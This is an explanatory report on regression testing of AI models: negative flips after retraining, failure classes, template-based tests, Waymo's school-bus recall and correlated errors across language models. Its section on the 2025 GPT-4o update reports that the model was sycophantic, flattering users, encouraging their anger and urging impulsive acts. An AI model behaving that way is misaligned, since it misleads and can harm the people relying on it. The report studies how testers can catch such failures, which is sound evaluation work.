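*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two versions of a model on one case using the *reliable change index*, borrowed from clinical psychologists, who use it to judge whether a patient has really improved. The index divides the change by its standard error, and a result above 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the old version passes 18 of 20 runs and the new one passes 14, the index is about 1.6, so the drop could easily be random. With the same pass rates over 50 runs each, it is about 2.6. *What Aggregate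 Scores Miss* (2026) compared versions of commercial models by running every item 50 times, and corrected for the false alarms that come from checking many items at once.

Testers still have to choose the required pass rate. *Test Before You Deploy* sets its thresholds by intuition and describes finding a better method as an open problem. The choice should depend on how much harm a failure causes. One failure in 20 may be tolerable when the failure is a clumsy summary, but not when it is a wrong drug dose.

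### Why a fixed failure can return

When a programmer fixes conventional software, code that doesn't depend on the changed lines behaves as before. Retraining a neural network can change all of its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, and each weight affects the output for many inputs. If developers add images of children in dark coats to the training set, the detector may get worse at finding cyclists. If they then retrain it to find cyclists, it may start missing the children again.

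Retraining can introduce new errors even if nobody changes the data. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If each copy was right on half of the images where they differed, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the test images without changing the accuracy.

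Yan and colleagues call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. A *positive flip* is the reverse. The *negative flip rate* over $N$ cases is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\text{old right on case } i,\ \text{new wrong on case } i)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a small improvement can hide many new errors. Suppose the old pedestrian detector misses 100 people in 10,000 images and the new one misses 90. The new version may have fixed 10 misses and introduced none, or fixed 60 and introduced 50. In the second case, the negative flip rate is 0.5%, and the child in the dark coat may be one of the 50.

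Two versions usually share many of their errors, because some images are hard for both. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues retrained a smaller network that got about 30% of images wrong. If the two versions' errors had been unrelated, about 21% of images would have been negative flips, but the measured rate was 6.4%. Training the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, especially where the old one was right, reduced that rate to 2.35% and hardly changed the overall error rate. Developers still have to test for the negative flips that remain.

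*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in language models that classify text. Changing only the random seed produced negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of cases across four tasks, while average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Switching to a larger model raised accuracy at recognising duplicate questions by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of cases were negative flips. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that, on tasks with more complex outputs, up to three in ten of a new model's errors were on cases the old model had got right.

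### Regressions in newer language models

These early studies used models far smaller than today's chatbots, but the problem persists. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined real updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Five of the updates were between successive versions of similar ability, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points.

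The old versions solved 43 to 125 problems in one set of programming tasks, and each update broke 10 to 17 of them. In a second set, they solved 121 to 296, and each update broke 17 to 40. Every update therefore broke at least 8% of the previously solved problems in the first set and more than 5% in the second. These percentages are shares of the problems the old version solved, so they are higher than Yan's rate would be for the same results.

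Sheng and Lu ran each problem once, with the randomness turned off. With it on, results can flip even when the model hasn't been updated. A model that passes a case 90% of the time will pass one run and fail the next with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A tester who leaves the randomness on first has to compare the old version with itself to measure how often this happens.

They also looked for ways to predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update. On multiple-choice questions, the old model had usually been less confident about the answers that later went wrong. On the first set of programming problems, its confidence predicted these changes barely better than chance, and no other signal worked for every task and update. A tester therefore can't safely drop a stored case just because the old model passed it with confidence.

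A new version can also get worse in ways that a pass criterion doesn't measure. Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, compared versions of code-writing models on whether their programs passed unit tests, how fast they ran, and whether they had faults such as syntax errors or duplicated code. They studied three kinds of update:

- *Fine-tuning*, or further training on a narrower dataset, increased syntax errors by up to 12% when the data came from other programming languages.
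- *Merging*, which combines the weights of several models, made programs less correct by up to 18% when one of the models wasn't specialised in code.
- *New releases* also brought regressions. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at including the imports and declarations its programs needed, and programs by the smaller GPT-4o-mini did up to 80% worse on running time than GPT-4o's.

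These are the worst results, not averages, and the models are now old. Readability and maintainability changed little, but a developer who checked only whether the programs gave the right answer would have missed the slower code.

A single changed answer may be noise, and an overall score can hide a real change. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to look for regressions in groups of related cases instead, which requires adding similar cases to each stored failure.

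### Learning from the failures of weaker versions

Stored failures can also help a tester find new ones. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early example from DeepMind, studied two *agents*, programs that learn to act by trial and error. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated human body standing and failed if the body fell. Once fully trained, the second agent let the body fall only once in about 110,000 attempts. A tester running random attempts would have needed more than the 300,000 used in training to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

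But earlier versions had failed often during training, and the researchers had records of those failures. They used them as follows.

1. For each attempt during training, record the starting situation (the shape of the track or the body's posture), how far training had got, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many starting situations at random and use this network to pick the one most likely to cause a failure.
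4. Run the final agent from that situation, and repeat from step 3 until it fails.

The method works best if the chance of failure is roughly the product of two parts,

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g$ is the difficulty of situation $x$ and $h$ is the weakness of version $\theta$. The second network can then learn which situations are difficult from weak versions that fail often. It doesn't need to know how weak the final version is, because $h$ doesn't affect which situation ranks highest.

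The table gives the median number of attempts needed to find one failure, across five agents of each kind.

| Agent | Random situations | Situations where earlier versions failed | Situations chosen by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 1,000 | no failures found | 5 |
| Simulated body | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

Prediction reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the body. For the body, the expected time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or to about 76 minutes including training the second network.

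The middle column shows the method closest to rerunning stored failures. For the bodies, it usually worked much better than random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five. For the car, fewer than 20 of the stored tracks could occur in the test, and the final agents handled all of them. Uesato and colleagues explain that an agent can learn to handle the situations it trained on without losing the underlying weakness. A detector that passes every stored case may also still have the weakness that caused those failures.

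They also estimated how often the agents failed. Because the tester had chosen hard situations, they had to weight each failure by how often its situation would normally arise, divided by how often the tester chose it. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 attempts for the body instead of 510,000, and 750 for the car instead of 11,000.

The approach depends on the final version failing in ways similar to earlier versions, and the researchers say it is insufficient if the failures are completely different. Similar failures are more plausible when the earlier versions come from the same training run than when they come from an unrelated model. The experiments also took place entirely in simulation, where the program can detect when the agent has failed.

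### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed its standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

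OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed.

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stored test sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results were generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to expert testers | Some said it felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to look for |
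| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | The update went ahead |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update |

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the test scores and user responses were good. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also used such ratings, so it probably shared the bias it was meant to detect.

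Tests built from past failures would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy only if sycophancy had already caused a recorded failure. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy. It had no test for this rule that could stop a release. Testers should therefore also write cases for known rules that a model hasn't yet broken.

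OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, expand its stored test sets and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to repair the model by changing its training and standing instructions.

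OpenAI's own account gives no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how well the new tests would have caught the failure. A developer in this position can check, because it has both the withdrawn version and the one it restored. Suppose that in a new test case, a user says they plan to put all their savings into a friend's business, and the model passes if it mentions the main risk. If the withdrawn version passes as often as the restored one, the case doesn't detect the problem and needs rewriting.

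### Keeping training and test failures apart

A developer who has collected a model's failures will want to train and test on them, but can't use the same case for both. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, used a program that places cars on pictures of roads to search for images on which a car detector failed. On ordinary test images, the detector had 98% *precision* (the share of its reported cars that were real) and 98% *recall* (the share of real cars that it found). The team collected 1,500 failures, added half to the training set and kept the other half for testing.

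On the half kept for testing, precision rose from 62% to 76% and recall from 74% to 87%. The usual cropping, flipping and blurring of existing training images raised precision to only 69% and recall to only 81%. These failures made useful training data, unlike the rotated digits with unseen pairs. But the retrained detector still did much worse on this kind of image than on ordinary ones, which the researchers could see only because they had kept some failures out of training.

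They then repeated the process, searching for new failures after each retraining. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they abandoned the fourth after more than 50 hours. Failures were becoming harder to find, but the third search still found images on which the detector's precision was only 53%. If they had kept testing only on the first set of failures, they would have seen most of the improvement but missed this remaining weakness.

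A test can also overstate a model's improvement if the developer has trained the model on very similar failures. Dreossi and colleagues' program had only 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, so many of the same roads and cars appeared in both the training and test halves, and the detector may have improved less on new roads than on the test. The recording of the child beside the van might contain 60 nearly identical frames. If 30 go into training and 30 into the test, the detector can pass by memorising that scene. The carmaker should instead put all the frames from one incident into either training or the test.

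The developer also needs a third group of cases, inputs that the old version handled correctly, to detect negative flips. Atreja and colleagues built a system that retrains small language models on their failures. It accepts a new version only if that version passes a set of failures and makes at most two new errors on a set of previously correct cases. Each model trains on corrected failures and some of its original training data. To keep the model from overcorrecting, the system adds inputs that resemble the failures but have a different right answer. In seven test scenarios, the system improved each model or left it no worse, while simple retraining on the failures reduced performance by up to 43 points. The researchers work for the company that developed the system, and the scenarios used synthetic logs.

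A limit of two errors suits only a small set or a very careful retraining method. At the rates Xie and colleagues found after changing only the random seed, a set of 1,000 cases would contain roughly 20 to 40 negative flips. Repeatedly adjusting a model to pass both sets makes their results less reliable, so some failures should stay unused until the final check.

A carmaker with only one recording of the failure can keep it for testing and train on newly staged or simulated scenes of children in dark coats. If developers have already trained on the recording, it is still worth rerunning, because a miss would show that the repair had failed even on the original case. A pass would be only weak evidence that the model will detect other children in dark coats.

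## From one failure to the class it belongs to

A retrained detector that finds the child in the dark coat on the original recording may still miss an adult in a dark coat, or the same child in a navy school uniform. The tester therefore also has to work out which other people the old detector missed for the same reason.

A *failure class* is all the cases that fail for the same underlying reason. Testers can't observe a class directly, so they take one failure, guess its cause, and use the guess to predict which other cases will fail.

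### Different causes, different tests

In the simulator, the detector missed the child in a dark coat in near darkness, but found the child in daylight and in a white coat. At least three explanations fit those results. The detector may need contrast between a person's clothes and the background. It may find dark figures at night only if they are large enough. Or the camera may turn the darkest parts of the image solid black, so that the detector never receives the child's outline. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three new tests.

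| Explanation | Adult in a dark coat at night, same distance | Adult in a dark coat at night, far enough away to look as small as the child | Child in a white coat against snow, by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little contrast | missed | missed | missed |
| Dark figure too small | found | missed | found |
| Camera loses dark detail | missed | missed | found |

The test with the distant adult doesn't help the tester choose among the three explanations, because they all predict a miss. The other two tests together distinguish all three. Each should use a batch of images.

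The explanations also lead to different stored tests and different repairs. If contrast is the problem, the tester should add tests with pale clothes against snow, which someone who had filed the failure under "children at night" would be unlikely to think of. If the camera is at fault, retraining can't recover detail that the camera didn't record, and the detector will probably miss dark-clothed cyclists too.

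A guess at the class can also be too narrow or too broad. "Children in dark coats" leaves out the adults the detector misses, while "anyone in near darkness" includes many people it detects easily. If only a tenth of the cases in a class fail, the tester needs ten times as many images to collect the same number of failures as it would take if every case failed.

### Widening a case

To find out how far a failure spreads, testers can again change one condition at a time, this time starting from the trigger and working outwards. They might lighten the coat in ten steps from black to white. If the misses stop at the fourth step, testers can store cases on either side of it. To find failures that need two new conditions at once, they can build a covering array of the conditions around the trigger.

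Text is easier to vary than street scenes, because a tester can write a sentence with gaps and fill them from lists of words. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing tool built around such templates. Suppose a model that judges whether reviews are positive or negative gets "I didn't enjoy the meal" wrong. The tester replaces the negation, the verb and the noun with gaps. Five negations, six positive verbs and ten nouns give 300 sentences. All of them should be negative, so nobody has to label them individually. On a template of this kind, one commercial system failed 76% of the time.

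CheckList arranges its tests in a grid, with the capabilities a model needs, such as handling negation or names, as rows and three types of test as columns. The simplest type has a known right answer, like the template above. The second changes an irrelevant detail, such as a city's name, and checks that the output stays the same. The third makes a change that should move the output in only one direction, if at all, such as adding an insult to a complaint, and checks that the output doesn't become more positive.

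Ribeiro and colleagues tried the tool on sentiment systems sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. When a sentence raised a bad expectation and then denied it, as in "I expected the food to be terrible, but it wasn't", all three failed at least 90% of the time. The Microsoft team responsible for one of these products had already tested it extensively, and still found new bugs with CheckList. (All of these systems are old, so the failure rates are history.)

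In one experiment, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours looking for bugs in a model that recognises duplicate questions. On average, people without guidance found 2.2 bugs each, those given a list of capabilities to test found 5.5, and those also given tools for generating tests from templates found 6.2. The templates raised the number of sentences per test from about 5 to nearly 200, yet most of the extra bugs came with the list, presumably because it reminded people of kinds of failure they would otherwise have overlooked. With so few participants, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be due to chance.

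Sentences from one template all have the same structure, so a model may pass them all and still fail when the same idea is worded differently. A tester can now give a language model one failed case and ask for a hundred versions that differ in wording, length and setting. Writing them used to take hours, but now checking them is the slower part, because rewriting a case may change its right answer. Versions from one model may also resemble each other more than real users' messages do.

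Language models might also help with the list of capabilities. In the position paper *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) suggest using them to extract, from written requirements such as safety rules for automated driving, the conditions that a system must handle. They report no trial of the idea and consider finding all of these conditions an open problem.

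### Repairing one case or the whole class

The paper is mainly about whether a developer should respond to a failure by repairing that one case or by trying to repair every case with the same cause. Chang and colleagues compare the two with a simplified calculation.

1. A system in use fails in $M$ scenarios, which fall into $K$ groups of equal size. All the scenarios in a group have the same cause.
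2. In each round, users run into one of the $M$ scenarios, and each is equally likely.
3. If the system still fails there, the developer attempts a repair. A repair aimed at the single scenario succeeds with probability $p_R$. A repair aimed at the whole group succeeds with probability $p_P$, which is lower, and otherwise changes nothing.
4. The rounds continue until the system handles every scenario.

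Suppose the developer repairs scenarios singly and $r$ of them remain. A round then fixes one with probability $r p_R / M$, so the next success takes $M/(r p_R)$ rounds on average. Adding these waits from $r = M$ down to $r = 1$ gives

$$E[T_R] = \frac{M}{p_R}\,H(M), \qquad H(M) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{M}$$

and the same reasoning for groups gives

$$E[T_P] = \frac{K}{p_P}\,H(K)$$

Mathematicians call this the *coupon collector's problem*, after the collector who needs one of every coupon and waits longest for the last few. With 1,000 scenarios and $p_R = 0.5$, repairing all of them one at a time takes about 15,000 rounds. The first 500 repairs take only about 1,400 of those rounds, while the last one takes 2,000.

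The next table compares this with group repairs at $p_P = 0.1$. Given their success rates, a scenario takes two attempts on average and a group takes ten.

| What the developer repairs | Average rounds until nothing fails | Average repair attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Single scenarios | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 groups of 10 | 5,200 | 1,000 |
| 500 groups of 2 | 34,000 | 5,000 |

Group repairs finish much sooner than single repairs when done in groups of ten, although each attempt is one-fifth as likely to succeed. They take more than twice as long as single repairs when done in pairs. The two approaches take the same time with groups of about four.

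Chang and colleagues treat every round as a laborious cycle of analysis, retraining and release. But in most of the later rounds, users meet a scenario that already works, so the developer has nothing to repair. If we count attempts instead of rounds, groups of ten save half the work rather than two-thirds.

The paper also calculates the backlog, meaning the failures that the developer has seen but not yet fixed. With repairs in groups of ten, the backlog peaks at about 230, only slightly below the 250 for single repairs, but after 5,000 rounds it falls to about 7, compared with 75 for single repairs. The paper claims that the backlog would be no worse even if every group contained only one scenario. This is true only if group repairs then succeed as often as single ones. If $p_P$ stays at 0.1, the paper's formula gives a peak of about 700.

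The calculation assumes that all scenarios come up equally often and that a repair never breaks anything that worked. Chang and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions but say that they affect the two approaches equally, which is doubtful. If nine scenarios in a group each come up once in 1,000 rounds and a tenth comes up once in a million, a developer who makes single repairs waits 2 million rounds on average to fix the tenth. A successful group repair, prompted by any of the other nine, fixes it after about 1,100 rounds. Some scenarios come up more often than others in real use, so grouping could be worth far more than the formula suggests, unless every scenario in a group is rare.

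Forgetting also affects single and group repairs differently. If fixing one scenario always breaks another that used to work, the number of failures never falls. A group repair that fixes ten scenarios and breaks one leaves nine fewer failures, though a larger change to the system may well break more than one.

The most important assumption is that the developer knows the groups. If the developer identifies the right group only half the time, and a wrong guess fixes nothing, $p_P$ falls to 0.05 and the average for 100 groups rises to about 10,400 rounds. If the developer is right one time in three, the average is about 15,600 rounds, slightly worse than repairing cases one at a time. Real failures also may not divide into separate groups. In the paper's example, a firetruck with flashing lights stands across a highway at night, a situation that involves yielding to public service vehicles,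 reacting to flashing lights and driving in low visibility.

Chang and colleagues chose the success rates for illustration and did not measure them. A developer can therefore use the formulas to work out how large and how recognisable the groups must be for group repairs to be worthwhile, but only evidence from real systems can establish whether failures form such groups. Chang and colleagues accept that an urgent failure needs an immediate patch, and that repairing failures one at a time may be enough when they have little in common.

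### The firetruck and the school bus

Chang and colleagues cite two events as evidence. In a fatal 2023 crash, an automated car hit a parked firetruck that had its lights on. In 2025, they report, a car with the same system had a "potentially fatal crash" involving a parked school bus. They infer that the developer had patched the firetruck scenario without addressing the cause it shared with the school bus scenario.

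The cited news reports don't support so close a comparison. ABC7, a San Francisco television station, reported a deadly crash in traffic on Interstate 680 in Walnut Creek, California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire truck. The school-bus report, from the car website InsideEVs, concerns a staged test, with the headline "Tesla Model Y driving on FSD knocks down kid-sized dummies". Autopilot and FSD (Full Self-Driving) are also different Tesla products. The paper's only evidence for the patch is a lack of reported firetruck crashes since.

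The two events may not even belong to the same failure class, because a car could handle one kind of situation well and the other badly. To avoid a truck parked in its path, a car has to detect a large stationary object. To protect children around a school bus, it has to stop for the bus's signals even when its own lane is clear, or detect a child in time to brake.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

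Public records describe another school-bus failure much more fully. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. It gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Waymo programs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, a car stopping or stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that the car was in the bus's way, even though the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The rule had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the fault depended on both the rule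 and the new predictions.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying still for an active school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The update also changed other behaviour around school buses. Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault.

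That explanation may never have covered all the violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, released video of 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

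Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports the district's complaint that five of the 19 violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo offered reassurance about software updates. Those five don't show that the repair failed, because Waymo was still installing it. Later violations are stronger evidence that it failed. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes one on 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January.

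Austin's count rose by about 1.5 a week before mid-November and 0.6 a week over the next two months. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo claimed a "material improvement", and the lower rate is consistent with that. But the later period included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, when school buses hardly run, and its five violations are too few for a firm comparison.

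*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, gives preliminary facts about one of the later cases. On the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first oncoming vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car then prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the software, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

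In the preliminary account, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, and there is no mention of the software determining that the car was in the way. This failure may therefore have a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired, although both look alike from the roadside because the car stops and then drives on too early. The new software could pass a replay of a September violation without ever relying on a remote assistant's answer. To cover this case, a tester would have to show remote assistants recordings of buses with and without active signals and count the wrong answers. The tester should also examine why the software needed to ask.

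Waymo may also have suspected that its cars had trouble recognising the signals. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to review data on different "light patterns and conditions". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the company also collected data on the district's buses that month, apparently to help its cars recognise and respond to the signals.

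In its preliminary account of March 2026, the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will investigate the causes of the incidents as well as assess the repair.

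Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know how many active school buses the cars met in those months, which included the summer holidays, and how many of those buses had cameras.

*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which something briefly blocked an officer who had been directing a car.

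A tester could group both with the school buses as temporary instructions that override the usual rules of the road, and write tests for other members of the group, such as a crossing guard's sign. These tests are useful because a car has to obey all such instructions, whatever makes it fail. But the group isn't necessarily a failure class. Neither the rule about priority vehicles nor a remote assistant's wrong answer has any obvious connection with closed lanes, so a developer shouldn't expect one repair to fix them all.

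## Borrowing failures from other models and applications

A carmaker with a new pedestrian detector has few failures of its own to learn from. But other companies' detectors have missed people, and human drivers have hit them, and the carmaker can turn those failures into tests too. The argument for doing so is:

1. Developers train many models on similar data, with similar methods and designs.
2. Models that are alike in these ways tend to fail on the same inputs.
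3. So an input that made another model fail is more likely to make this one fail than a random input is.

Even a weak tendency to fail together is useful when failures are rare. Suppose two detectors each miss a share $r$ of pedestrians, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the detectors always fail together. The second detector then fails on an image that the first got wrong with probability

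$$r + \rho(1-r)$$

If two models each miss 1% of images and their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, the second model has a 10.9% chance of missing an image that the first one missed. That is about 11 times its chance of missing a random image.

### Photographs that fooled one network

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a test set called ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had got wrong. They downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of animal and object and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded every photograph that the networks recognised in any of ten croppings, or whose right label received more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same mistake could appear, and checked by eye that the remaining photographs were clear and had only one right label. Of 81,413 dragonfly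 photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter and 80 entered the final set of 7,500 photographs.

Ordinary classifiers recognise at least 90% of the usual photographs of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got about 2% right, and so did DenseNet-121, which has a different design and wasn't used to choose the photographs. The researchers estimated that their graduate students could recognise about 90% of the same photographs.

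Some of the mistakes suggest why different networks failed together. Photographs of nails often show wood, and photographs of shovels often show snow, so a network can learn to label an image "nail" when it contains wood. Any network trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcut.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to separate the effects of training data and network design. Training a ResNet-50 on pictures of scenes before the usual photographs didn't help (accuracy was 1.6%), but the network was still trained on the usual photographs last, so this is weak evidence about a network never trained on them. Training first on about 14 million photographs raised accuracy to 11.4%. Changing the design helped more. By 2021, without any extra photographs, a larger network of a newer design had reached 22.4%, and a vision transformer, which works quite differently, had reached 28.2%. These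 scores are dated, but even the transformer failed on 72% of the pictures, which the researchers had chosen without using it.

The photographs don't form a single failure class. Training a ResNet-50 on 80% of them didn't improve its performance on the other 20%. Failures also don't always carry over from one model to another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which the errors of the language model BERT didn't reliably transfer to the weaker GPT-1.

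### Language models that give the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counts how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong answers at random |
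|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points) or had the same base architecture (by 7.6 points), after controlling for other features. Accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

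Part of this agreement may have nothing to do with the models' training. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two strangers would also agree more often than random guessers. Models that guess may also favour the same letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, after accounting for overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for particular answer letters, though this depended on one small model. And if the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same error, which would make accurate models look especially alike.

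In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, even after correcting for how often other models chose each wrong answer. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing together their answers to open-ended questions, because texts with common patterns compress better. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

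The effect of bad answer keys is harder to settle. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined small models that estimate quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average error by only about 5%. Bad labels matter more for a model that is right 92% of the time, because if 4% of the labels are wrong, they could account for half of its 8% apparent error rate.

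### How often a borrowed failure recurs

Kim and colleagues' figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. A tester who borrows one model's failure to test another needs to know how often the second model fails where the first did, and whether that is more often than it usually fails. Three studies from 2026 allow this comparison.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose correctly 91–93% of the time on one dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

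*FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on classifying 483 passages about finance. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 wrong, including the same 27.

In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) searched for questions about meetings that AI assistants answered badly, then tested each assistant on the questions the others had failed. The strongest model was GPT-5.2-chat, and the weaker ones were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

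| Failure found in | Tried on | Chance of failing too | Target's usual failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model | A leading model from another company | about 60% | 8% | Hossain and colleagues |
| A small open-weight model | A leading model | about 14% | 11% | Hossain and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 7% | *FinGREAT* |
| A weaker assistant | GPT-5.2-chat | 17–20% | 5% | Khairy and colleagues |
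| GPT-5.2-chat | A weaker assistant | 51–54% | 10–15% | Khairy and colleagues |

(The first two rows are calculations from the published correlations and average accuracies. The usual rates in the last two rows come from questions that a program had already chosen for difficulty, so random questions would probably produce fewer failures.)

In every row, a borrowed failure is more likely than usual to recur, but in the second row the difference is so small that borrowing hardly helps. The best source of failures is a model at least about as capable as the one under test. Questions that a strong model gets wrong are usually hard for weaker models too, but a strong model can often answer questions that a weak one gets wrong.

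A model's company or family is a less reliable guide to shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' study, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors with each other as three of Google's Gemini models did. Small models from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than models from different families on one dataset, and more on another. A large difference in design does seem to matter. In two text-labelling tasks in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), the errors of models built like today's chatbots overlapped with each other about 2.2 times as much as with those of RoBERTa, a different type of language model.

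None of these studies establishes why leading models fail together. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. They tested whether giving three small models similar additional training would produce the strong correlation found among leading models, and it didn't. Some of the shared errors may also come from ambiguous or mislabeled questions, which would be useless as tests. The argument's conclusion is therefore better supported than the explanation in its first two steps.

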